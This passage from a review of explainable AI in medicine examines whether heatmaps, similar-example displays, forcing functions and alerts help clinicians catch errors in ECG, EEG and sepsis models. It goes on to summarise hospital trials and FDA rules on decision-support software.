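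Heatmaps fit the persuasion account less well. If heatmaps were persuasive in themselves, Jabbour and colleagues' biased models should have done more harm with them than without, but the estimated harm was slightly smaller with them. However, Müller cites several experiments in which heatmaps increased agreement with an AI without improving accuracy. In another experiment, people guessed ages from photographs of faces just as well with distorted heatmaps as with real ones. Both kinds of map may have persuaded them equally, but it is at least as likely that they ignored both.

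None of the clinical studies included the most direct test, an explanation with no relevant content. The available evidence suggests that a written reason can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and that a heatmap alone does so less reliably. The Siena experiment is consistent with this, as written explanations of ECG advice made doctors less likely to keep a right answer.

### The cost of checking

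A second possibility is that clinicians could detect errors from explanations but seldom find it worth the effort. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose argument Müller takes up, say that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. A heatmap on a chest X-ray does little to help them verify it, because a clinician who wants to know whether the coloured area shows pneumonia still has to read that part of the X-ray, as she would have without the AI.

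Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with a written explanation and 43.1 with both. The written explanation therefore added almost a fifth to the time, but participants spent no longer on cases with poor explanations than on cases with good ones. Someone who noticed that an explanation contradicted the X-ray would probably look again, so participants probably spent most of the extra time reading the explanations and little of it checking them.

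This account explains null results well. If checking a heatmap means doing the task again, most people will skip the check and decide as they would have without the heatmap. The intensive care doctors who spent hardly any longer on dosing advice when it came with an explanation may have done this.

It accounts less well for the written explanations, which changed decisions. Kayser and colleagues' participants had read the text and had a reason to check it, because the researchers had promised double pay to the most accurate 20%. Effort may matter more in a hospital, where doctors get no extra pay for spending longer on one patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

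### Attention

Marks on an image also direct the reader's attention. They are likely to help when they point to something the reader had missed, and to do harm when the abnormality is somewhere unmarked.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested correct explanations in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Every X-ray came with a correct written diagnosis, and a random half also had arrows that correctly pointed to the area supporting it. A senior radiologist had prepared the diagnoses and arrows, but about half of the doctors believed they came from an AI.

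In the six cases the researchers could analyse, the arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The radiologists were already right about most cases, but they too seemed to benefit from the arrows on the hardest X-ray, which fits with the arrows showing them something they had overlooked.

Persuasion could also explain this result. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as right whenever the doctor agreed with the advice, so their gain in accuracy is a gain in agreement. A doctor who saw pneumonia where the arrow pointed scored the same as one who saw nothing there but trusted the arrow. The two would respond differently to a wrong arrow, but the experiment included none. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject incorrect advice.

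Eye tracking gives clearer evidence about attention. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with and without AI prompts. The AI gave false negatives on 14 of the 60 mammograms, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. In these cases, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. They also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. The prompts were advice, not explanations, but a heatmap could have the same effect because it also marks some areas and leaves others blank.

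The opposite error occurs on normal images, where a heatmap may highlight an area even though there is nothing to find. Müller describes a study in which heatmaps made medical experts more accurate when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

An AI's output can influence the same reader both by drawing attention to missed findings and by persuasion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons whenever they revised a reading after seeing an AI's output. They cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI when they changed the grade, but cited trust most often when they changed only their confidence.

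Müller's distinction between location and meaning explains much of this evidence. Heatmaps show which parts of an image the AI used, but not what it detected there. Highlights have long helped people find targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, while misplaced ones have made them worse at it. A highlight adds little when the reader already knows where to look and has to decide what a feature means.

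### Experience

Many developers assume that experienced clinicians will catch errors that novices miss. The best test of this in medical images, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, did not include explanations. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested grades. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. The review reports these results for the later mammograms.

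| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right but differed more when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

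Two studies bear on whether experts make better use of explanations than less expert clinicians. In the Milan study, heatmaps cut the rate at which radiologists followed altered grades from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced and from 30.0% to about 17% among the most experienced. The drop in percentage points was larger for the least experienced, but both groups avoided roughly half of their errors, and each group contained only two people. Gaube and colleagues' title says that non-specialists benefit from explanations, but the two groups' gains differed by only about 2 points, and the main analysis did not test whether that difference was larger than chance would produce.

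Differences between individuals may matter more than seniority. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so nobody was practised at judging age by eye. The participants estimated alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation made of heatmaps and similar images from the training data.

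The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the prediction. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, but that further change could easily have been due to chance. With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. The only useful predictor was whether participants said afterwards that the explanations had helped, so a hospital could not use it to decide in advance who should receive them.

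Much of the variation came from how closely participants followed the model, whose own error was only 9.4 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. The second participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Neither case shows that the participant used explanations to tell good predictions from bad ones.

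Nicolson and colleagues conclude that clinicians respond very differently to explanations. This is plausible, but their design cannot establish it because the study had no comparison group that repeated the task without explanations. Ten people in such a group would also have improved or declined by different amounts. Average confidence rose slightly at the last stage while trust in the model did not, and practice might also explain this.

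### From images to signals

The exact figures from these studies should not be applied to heart and brain recordings. Müller excluded graphs and time series, and at least 62% of the reviewed experiments used laypeople, while fewer than 9% used experts in the subject of the images. The clinical studies also contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. Some of the mechanisms should still apply, because they depend more on the person interpreting the data than on the type of data.

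The effect of mismatched explanations is the most worrying of these, because signal models seem especially likely to produce them. A model that misclassifies inflammation around the heart as a blocked artery can still give a good explanation of its wrong advice, and a heatmap method that tends to highlight tall peaks can give a poor explanation of a correct alarm. If doctors respond as Kayser and colleagues' participants did, they will accept too many false alarms and reject too many correct ones.

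Doctors will probably also find it harder to spot an irrelevant highlight on an ECG than on a chest X-ray. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could in principle see that the highlight lay over bone, but this hardly helped them. A biased ECG model might highlight a plausible part of the heartbeat while responding to the wrong feature of it.

The findings on attention depend on the length of the recording. A standard ECG fits on one page, and a trained reader can inspect every lead in well under a minute. Readers seldom have trouble finding the right place, which may be why marks on the trace changed where the Würzburg physicians looked without clearly making them more accurate. Continuous EEG is closer to mammography because a reader may have to find a half-minute seizure in a day of recording. Marks could save a great deal of searching, but they could also lead the reader to skim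 the unmarked hours and become even less likely to notice a seizure that the model missed.

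## Interface designs meant to help clinicians catch errors

A doctor can glance at a heatmap, see colour in a sensible place and accept the model's answer without checking it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by showing clinicians something easier to judge than a heatmap, and by changing when or whether they see the model's answer. Some of the largest experiments used members of the public, so it is often unclear how far the results apply to clinicians.

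### Similar heartbeats and an editable trace

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh and colleagues, 2021) presents a display for a model that sorts single heartbeats into four classes: normal beats, supraventricular ectopic beats (early beats that start above the lower chambers), ventricular ectopic beats (which start in the lower chambers), and fusion beats (which blend a ventricular beat with a normal one).

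The network turns each beat into 32 numbers, and the software shows the clinician the 50 training beats whose numbers are closest to those of the patient's beat. A bar chart counts how many of the 50 belong to each class, and the largest class is the prediction. The clinician can also overlay any of the 50 traces. The prediction is well supported if, for example, 45 of the beats are normal and the traces nearly coincide, but she has reason to doubt it if the beats are split between classes and the traces differ widely.

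An editor lets a clinician stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the patient's beat and see how the neighbours change. A clinician who thinks the model is relying on the width of the beat can test this by changing the width.

Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students tried the display, thinking aloud as they judged 12 beats in each of three conditions. The model was wrong about four of the 12. In the comparison condition, participants saw the predicted class, its probability and a heatmap from LIME, a post hoc method that alters the signal many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output.

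| | Heatmap and probability | Similar beats | Similar beats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the heatmap, participants agreed with the model slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the correct class at some point and then convinced themselves that the model's wrong answer was correct. One said a beat did not look normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found features to justify the label.

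Showing similar beats made participants less likely to agree with wrong predictions but no less likely to agree with right ones, which few explanations have done. However, the evidence is weak. Each condition seems to have used a different set of 12 beats, so the four wrong predictions may have been easier to spot in some conditions than in others. No condition showed the prediction without an explanation, so similar beats may have been no better than no explanation. Participants who did not agree with a wrong prediction often asked for more information instead of naming the right class, so accuracy may have improved by less than the table suggests.

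The editor made no measurable difference, but participants always used it last, so the comparison is unreliable. Ten participants used it to test ideas about the model. They seldom opened it when the neighbours all agreed, so it would rarely expose the model's confident errors. The students often could not think of anything to test.

The editor can also make people more confident for a bad reason. One physician thought the model had called a beat ventricular because it was narrow. The physician stretched the beat, saw its neighbours become more normal, and felt surer that the original beat was ventricular. But another participant pointed out that ventricular beats usually have a broad QRS complex. Unless the first physician meant the length of the whole beat, the test had strengthened the physician's belief in a rule that is the opposite of the clinical one. The interactive sepsis display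 that Fredriksdotter and colleagues tested also raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

Sessions averaged 52 minutes for 36 beats, including demonstrations and interviews. Thinking aloud slows people down, but even if they worked several times faster, the method would suit an occasional disputed ECG better than routine reading.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Another approach keeps the explanation unchanged but interrupts the clinician's habit of accepting the AI's answer, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 members of the public, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. In one design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited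 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals. The table gives the results for finding the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation, shown at once | AI with explanation, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

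The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who had no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy on the other meals must have fallen, from about 72% to 67% going by the figures. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for their own judgement first over making them wait briefly.

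People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its display by staff preference might therefore pick one that protects less against the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true for choosing the best replacement, but people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't both improved by about 20 percentage points at finding the ingredient to replace.

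Results from clinical tasks are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared ways of combining readers and AI in the Siena ECG experiment and in studies of knee scans, X-rays and endoscopy. Requiring readers to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice was not the most accurate method in any of the four. Showing the advice from the start was best for ECGs, though the two groups of readers in Siena may have differed in skill. In the other three, the best method hid the AI's advice from all readers. One reader gave a diagnosis, and if the AI disagreed, a second reader who had seen neither opinion decided. This method was 87% accurate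 for knee scans, 89% for X-rays and 85% for endoscopy.

Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of each reader. If everyone's errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of the hidden arrangement is

Accuracy = ah + a(1 − h)h + (1 − a)h²

This is the earlier formula for final accuracy with RAIR and RSR both replaced by h, because the second reader now decides who was right. For readers who are right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, it gives 74.4%, slightly below the 76.2% that the doctors in the earlier example reached with visible advice. If the readers are also right 80% of the time, it gives 89.6%. The arrangement therefore helps mainly when the second reader is skilled. The formula is optimistic, since a difficult trace can mislead both readers. The knee-scan result may also be a calculation from existing readings, because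 that experiment compared only the other two arrangements.

In those two examples, 44 and 32 cases in 100 would need a second reader. Cabitza and colleagues count a required first judgement as even more work, at two decisions for every case. For a ten-second ECG the extra decision may take a minute, but reading a day of EEG before seeing any advice would remove most of the reason for having the model. Hiding the AI also makes explanations irrelevant, because clinicians never see them.

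### Making a check cheaper than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. Someone who receives an AI's answer can do the task herself, check the answer, or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, a person who checks ends up right with probability q, being right is worth V to her, and checking costs effort c. Checking is then worthwhile if

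(q − a) × V > c

An explanation does not lower c if verifying it takes as much work as doing the task, as with the heatmaps on chest X-rays. The condition also implies that clinicians have less reason to check a more accurate model. If a careful check gives the right answer 98% of the time, it raises accuracy by 18 percentage points when the AI is right 80% of the time, but by only 3 points when the AI is right 95% of the time.

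The researchers tested the argument in five experiments with 731 members of the public, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn along its route, and whenever the answer was wrong, the line went through a wall. The line did not clearly change over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large mazes, where finding the route unaided is slow. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because it was tedious to follow. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

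In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown about three wrong answers. The design also depends on software that can recognise the error, and a hospital with such software would use it to correct the model.

Even the plain line is a better explanation than is usually possible in medicine. An unbroken route from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, but a doctor can't confirm anything about a coronary artery from shading on an ST segment. The nearest equivalent on an ECG is probably a measurement. If the screen shows a QRS width of 140 milliseconds and marks where the complex starts and ends, a doctor can check the marks in seconds. This works only for diagnoses that follow from a measurement.

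Hwang and colleagues' sleep display offered roughly this kind of check by drawing boxes around the wave shapes described in the scoring manual, but technicians still caught no more of the AI's errors. This may be because a trained technician can judge a 30-second epoch quickly, so checking the boxes saved little work. Such marks might help more on tasks that take an expert a long time but have answers that are easy to verify.

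### Cues that leave the decision open

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the 2026 study of sepsis treatment, Sivaraman and colleagues treated an AI display as a collection of separate pieces of information, or cues, and examined how each affected clinicians' reasoning. Their model found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and used them to produce eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the case, the risk of a bad outcome, how often other doctors had chosen a given treatment, and whether patients who received that treatment had fared differently. Some displays also recommended a treatment.

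The researchers first observed six intensive care teams on their rounds. They then asked 25 fellows, who are doctors training in a specialty after residency, to think aloud while treating four complex patients. Each fellow treated three patients with different displays and one without AI.

One patient had received a lot of fluid and needed more and more oxygen. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. Mentioning diuretics may have been enough to make fellows consider them.

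For another patient, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease as unusual, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked for more evidence and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six without AI gave her more than a litre. A cue listing the features she shared with similar patients did not visibly influence anyone. That list closely resembles the one that made almost no difference to doses in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment. Pointing out a patient's unusual features may therefore prompt more thought than listing typical ones.

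The study did not measure whether any of these decisions were better. The first patient's own doctors had not given diuretics, and nobody judged which choice was right. Cues about other doctors' habits also led fellows to abandon plans that few colleagues had chosen, which would help only when the majority was right.

The later experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues with 228 physicians did measure quality, and its results give some reason for caution. The researchers expected that offering several options, or only options to avoid, would protect physicians from poor advice by making them think for themselves. Physicians who saw two or three options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, while physicians without AI chose those same options 15.6% of the time. The shift was about as large when the options were poor. When the list of treatments to avoid wrongly included good ones, physicians chose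 those 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%.

Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation instead of a list. Others found it frustrating when the AI gave conflicting options with similar confidence. Offering several options evidently does not guarantee that clinicians will think independently. But all these lists named treatments, so the result is weak evidence about cues that only flag an unusual feature.

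### Doubt, silence and help on request

An interface can also show clinicians when a model is uncertain. The simplest way is to display a probability, but that did little in the two studies that examined it closely. In the meal experiment, showing people the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not significantly improve their decisions. In Suresh and colleagues' study, a high probability reassured clinicians when it matched their own view, but otherwise they had trouble knowing what to do with the number.

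Participants made more use of disagreement among the similar beats. In one case most of these beats were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal beats had a P wave while the patient's beat did not. The supraventricular ones also lacked a P wave, so the participant correctly chose that class. All 14 participants gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid traces varied a lot. This protects against wrong predictions when the similar beats vary, but not when all 50 are consistent.

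A model can also be designed to give no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a model would be right about 90 of 100 ECGs, but it withholds its answers on the 20 where its confidence is lowest. If 12 of those answers would have been right, the model is right about 78 of the remaining 80, or 97.5%. The doctor sees two wrong answers instead of ten, but she has more reason to accept those two because the answers she sees are more often right. Withholding answers helps with the other 20 ECGs only if she reads them better alone than with unreliable advice.

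Clinicians may also dislike displays that withhold recommendations. Some of the sepsis displays made no recommendation about a treatment if fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received it. One fellow thought such a display could have been the most useful but complained that it "never really provided an answer". Missing recommendations are probably most common for complex patients, because few past patients resemble them.

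Flagging bad recordings is a more modest use of the same idea. In *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) describe a model for a Brazilian telemedicine company. It warns technicians when an ECG is unreadable, so that they can repeat it before the patient leaves. At the usual rate of bad recordings, 68% of its warnings were right, but it caught only 42% of the unreadable ECGs. All nine staff members interviewed found heatmaps useful for this purpose. They may well be right, because a technician can use the heatmap to look for a loose electrode, and a false alarm only means repeating the recording. The researchers had planned a long-term study of whether the heatmaps improved technicians' work, but had not yet run it.

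Grundgeiger and colleagues suggested showing support on ECGs only when the clinician requests it, and several fellows in the sepsis study also wanted to form their own view first. One said she would think harder about a flagged heart rate only if the first treatment was not working. But a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for support. Sivaraman and colleagues note that cues the fellows had not requested, such as unusual features, sometimes influenced them for the better.

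### Teaching clinicians where a model fails

Clinicians could also learn a model's weak points before they use it. The heartbeat model classified 98.3% of all beats correctly, but only about 70% of supraventricular and fusion beats, which were rare in its training data. Participants knew only that its overall performance was high. When the neighbours of a supraventricular beat looked wrong, they did not consider that the model had been trained on few such beats, although they understood this readily when the researchers explained it. Suresh and colleagues therefore recommend a short introduction to the training data and how it affects the model's performance.

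Lucic and colleagues showed staff a mock fact sheet of this kind, which warned that the model had been trained on few patients over 80. Staff thought it would suit managers and doctors, but not technicians in the middle of a recording. The researchers suggest training technicians with pairs of ECGs, one faulty and one with the fault replaced. Neither study tested whether such training helps people catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand, so it may help to put the warning on the screen as well.

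A doctor who knows the model's weak point still does not know which outputs to doubt. Supraventricular beats made up 2.7% of the data, and the model missed about three in ten of them. If it called all the missed ones normal, roughly one in 110 of its "normal" labels would be on a supraventricular beat. The doctor would still have to search more than a hundred "normal" beats to find one of these errors, unless the display also showed which beats had supraventricular neighbours.

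## Use in hospitals and what regulators require

Experiments with on-screen cases measure only clinicians' decisions, but studies in hospitals can also measure patient outcomes. Researchers have run several such studies with models that read heart and brain signals. Most compared patients whose clinicians received a model's output with patients whose clinicians did not, so they measured the effect of the advice.

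### Screening for a weak heart

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Clinicians measure it with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram, but patients with a low ejection fraction may have no symptoms that would prompt a scan. In the EAGLE trial (Yao et al., 2021), a deep learning model analyzed routine ECGs and flagged patients who might need an echocardiogram. The trial covered 22,641 patients from 45 Mayo Clinic practices, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

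The researchers randomised care teams, not patients, so a clinician either always received the model's results or never did. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram. The report in the patient's record gave the result, a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining got follow-up emails. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* explains that clinicians also saw the estimated probability of a low ejection fraction and that the decision remained theirs.

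Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019) write in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* that they developed the clinicians' report over several rounds with groups of physicians. But a general description of an algorithm is the same for every patient, so it cannot show why the model flagged a particular patient.

| | With AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
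| All patients: low ejection fraction diagnosed within 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Patients with a positive AI result: had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Patients with a positive AI result: low ejection fraction diagnosed | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The last two rows are possible because the model also ran on the ECGs of patients in the usual-care group, whose clinicians were not shown the results. For every 100 patients with a positive result, the AI group had 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses than the usual-care group. The yield of these extra scans was about 43%, slightly better than the 38% for scans that clinicians ordered without the model's help, so the advice evidently led clinicians to patients worth scanning.

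Half the patients with a positive result still had no scan, and nobody knows how many of them had a weak heart. Their clinicians may have correctly dismissed false alarms or missed real disease. Calculating RAIR and RSR, the two ratios that separate these possibilities, requires a correct diagnosis for every patient, but routine care provides one only for patients who are tested.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar trial with hospital inpatients. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review that compares the two trials, says the alerts again improved diagnosis, but in a different way. Ward doctors asked cardiologists to see more of the high-risk patients, and the scans they ordered found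 more disease, although they did not order scans more often. The review adds that neither trial was designed to show whether patients' health improved.

### A warning that names no disease

Lin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to two groups. In one group, the physician received an AI report on the patient's ECG and a warning if the model predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* calls this the only randomised trial in its review to report a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

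The difference is about one fewer death per 140 patients. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true benefit could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The reduction came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard of death (roughly, the risk of dying on a given day) was 31% lower. Those were the patients whose physicians got warnings, which makes a real effect more likely.

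Each physician could have patients in both groups. If the warnings taught physicians to worry about certain traces, patients in the comparison group would have benefited too, and the trial would understate the effect.

A physician cannot confirm a high risk of death by looking at an ST segment, but she can still respond to the warning by examining the patient, ordering tests or moving the patient to intensive care. The Australian intensive care staff interviewed about alerts said they would assess the patient anyway.

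*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* identified 11 prospective trials of AI-read ECGs. In one of them, the randomised trial ARISE, AI-assisted triage of suspected heart attacks shortened the time to treatment. This is again evidence about the model's output rather than explanations of it.

### Seizures in newborns

Pavel and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, tested software called ANSeR in eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. They randomly split 264 newborns who needed EEG monitoring into two groups. For half of the newborns, the monitor also displayed the probability of a seizure as a real-time trend. The researchers compared what staff identified at the cot with the seizures on the recordings.

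| | EEG with the algorithm | EEG alone |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Newborns without seizures whom staff thought had them | 15 of 96 (16%) | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| Hours with seizures that staff identified | 177 of 268 (66%) | 177 of 391 (45%) |

The algorithm did not help staff recognise which newborns had seizures. The results in the first two rows were worse with the algorithm, though both differences could easily be chance. It did help staff recognise when seizures happened, and the percentage of seizure hours they found was 21 percentage points higher with it (95% confidence interval 4 to 37). Staff in both groups found the same number of seizure hours, and the percentages differ because the newborns monitored by EEG alone had more seizure hours in total. The interval is wide because one or two newborns with very long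 seizures could change these percentages considerably.

The result for hours fits the idea that marks help most when a reader has to search a long recording. A nurse can use a rising trend to decide when to look at the EEG. The trend is continuously updated advice with no reason given for the rise, so she has to judge from the EEG whether it is right. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* reports that many units do not have someone who can do this available around the clock. It also describes the trial of ANSeR as the only multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns so far.

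### Sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, searches hospital records for signs of sepsis. Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on its use in more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

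*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* notes that this was a cohort study, not a randomised trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones. A well-staffed ward may respond faster and also treat its patients better in other ways. Statistical adjustment can remove some of that difference, but only for recorded factors.

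*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of screening for atrial fibrillation in England. Among high-risk patients, clinicians diagnosed the condition or a related one in 5.63% of those randomly assigned to screening and 4.93% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among patients assigned to screening who took the test, the figure was 9.41%, so counting only those who accepted the invitation made the benefit look several times larger. The TREWS result also rests on comparing people who acted with people who did not.

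Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is more modest. The same sepsis review describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Earlier antibiotics should help patients, but this result alone does not show that they did.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. It concludes that clinicians can come to trust such a system without understanding machine learning in depth. Experience with the alerts, endorsement by experts and the freedom to decide for themselves mattered more. This trust depends on the system's general record and does not help a clinician tell which alert is wrong.

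Many more hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in independent testing it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Ignoring most alerts is understandable when there are about seven false alarms for every real one, but the 13% figure does not show whether the alerts staff ignored were the false ones.

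One reason for the poor performance, according to the same article, is that the model had partly learned to detect when a doctor already suspected sepsis. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. An explanation could in principle have exposed this. If the list beside an alert had put "blood culture ordered" at the top, a doctor would have seen that the alert was based on her own suspicion. Clinicians can read such lists, as Watson and colleagues found with Shapley values, but none of these hospital studies tested whether a list would have changed how staff responded.

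### Heatmaps on sale

None of the studies above randomised whether clinicians saw an explanation. In the randomised trials, one group received the model's output and any accompanying information, while the other received neither. The trials therefore cannot show whether explanations contributed to the benefits or could have added to them. In EAGLE, for example, a heatmap might have persuaded more clinicians to order a scan, or helped them recognise when one was unnecessary.

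PMcardio, the ECG reader described at the start, nevertheless offers heatmaps to hospitals and other organisations, and to individuals on its professional subscription. In Powerful Medical's screenshots, the alert for a suspected heart attack appears first, with a button that opens the explanation. PMcardio's model works with 2.5-second segments of the ECG.

Clinicians see the alert before the explanation, much as readers in the Siena experiment saw the advice first. They also decide whether to look at the explanation. A doctor who already believes the alert has little reason to press the button, and one who presses it cannot check at the bedside whether the map is faithful to the model. A hospital could easily record how often clinicians open these maps and whether they change their minds afterwards.

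### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four conditions that the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
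2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition comes close to making explanation a legal test. However, software must meet all four conditions to avoid being regulated as a medical device, and models that read signals fail the first. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts an ECG waveform as a pattern and defines a signal broadly enough to include an EEG. A company that sells an ECG model is therefore selling a medical device, whether or not the model includes a heatmap.

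The guidance contains many examples, and these are the closest to the systems in the hospital studies.

| Software | How the FDA treats it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects atrial fibrillation from an ECG waveform | Device | Analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Combines ST changes stated in an ECG report with blood tests to find possible heart attacks | Device | Gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
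| Uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating | Device | Analyses a pattern for an urgent decision |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from a patient's medical information | Device | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation that a monitoring report has already diagnosed | Not a device if it meets the other conditions | Offers options based on medical information |

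The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It defines automation bias to include both following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and says the bias increases when people have to act quickly.

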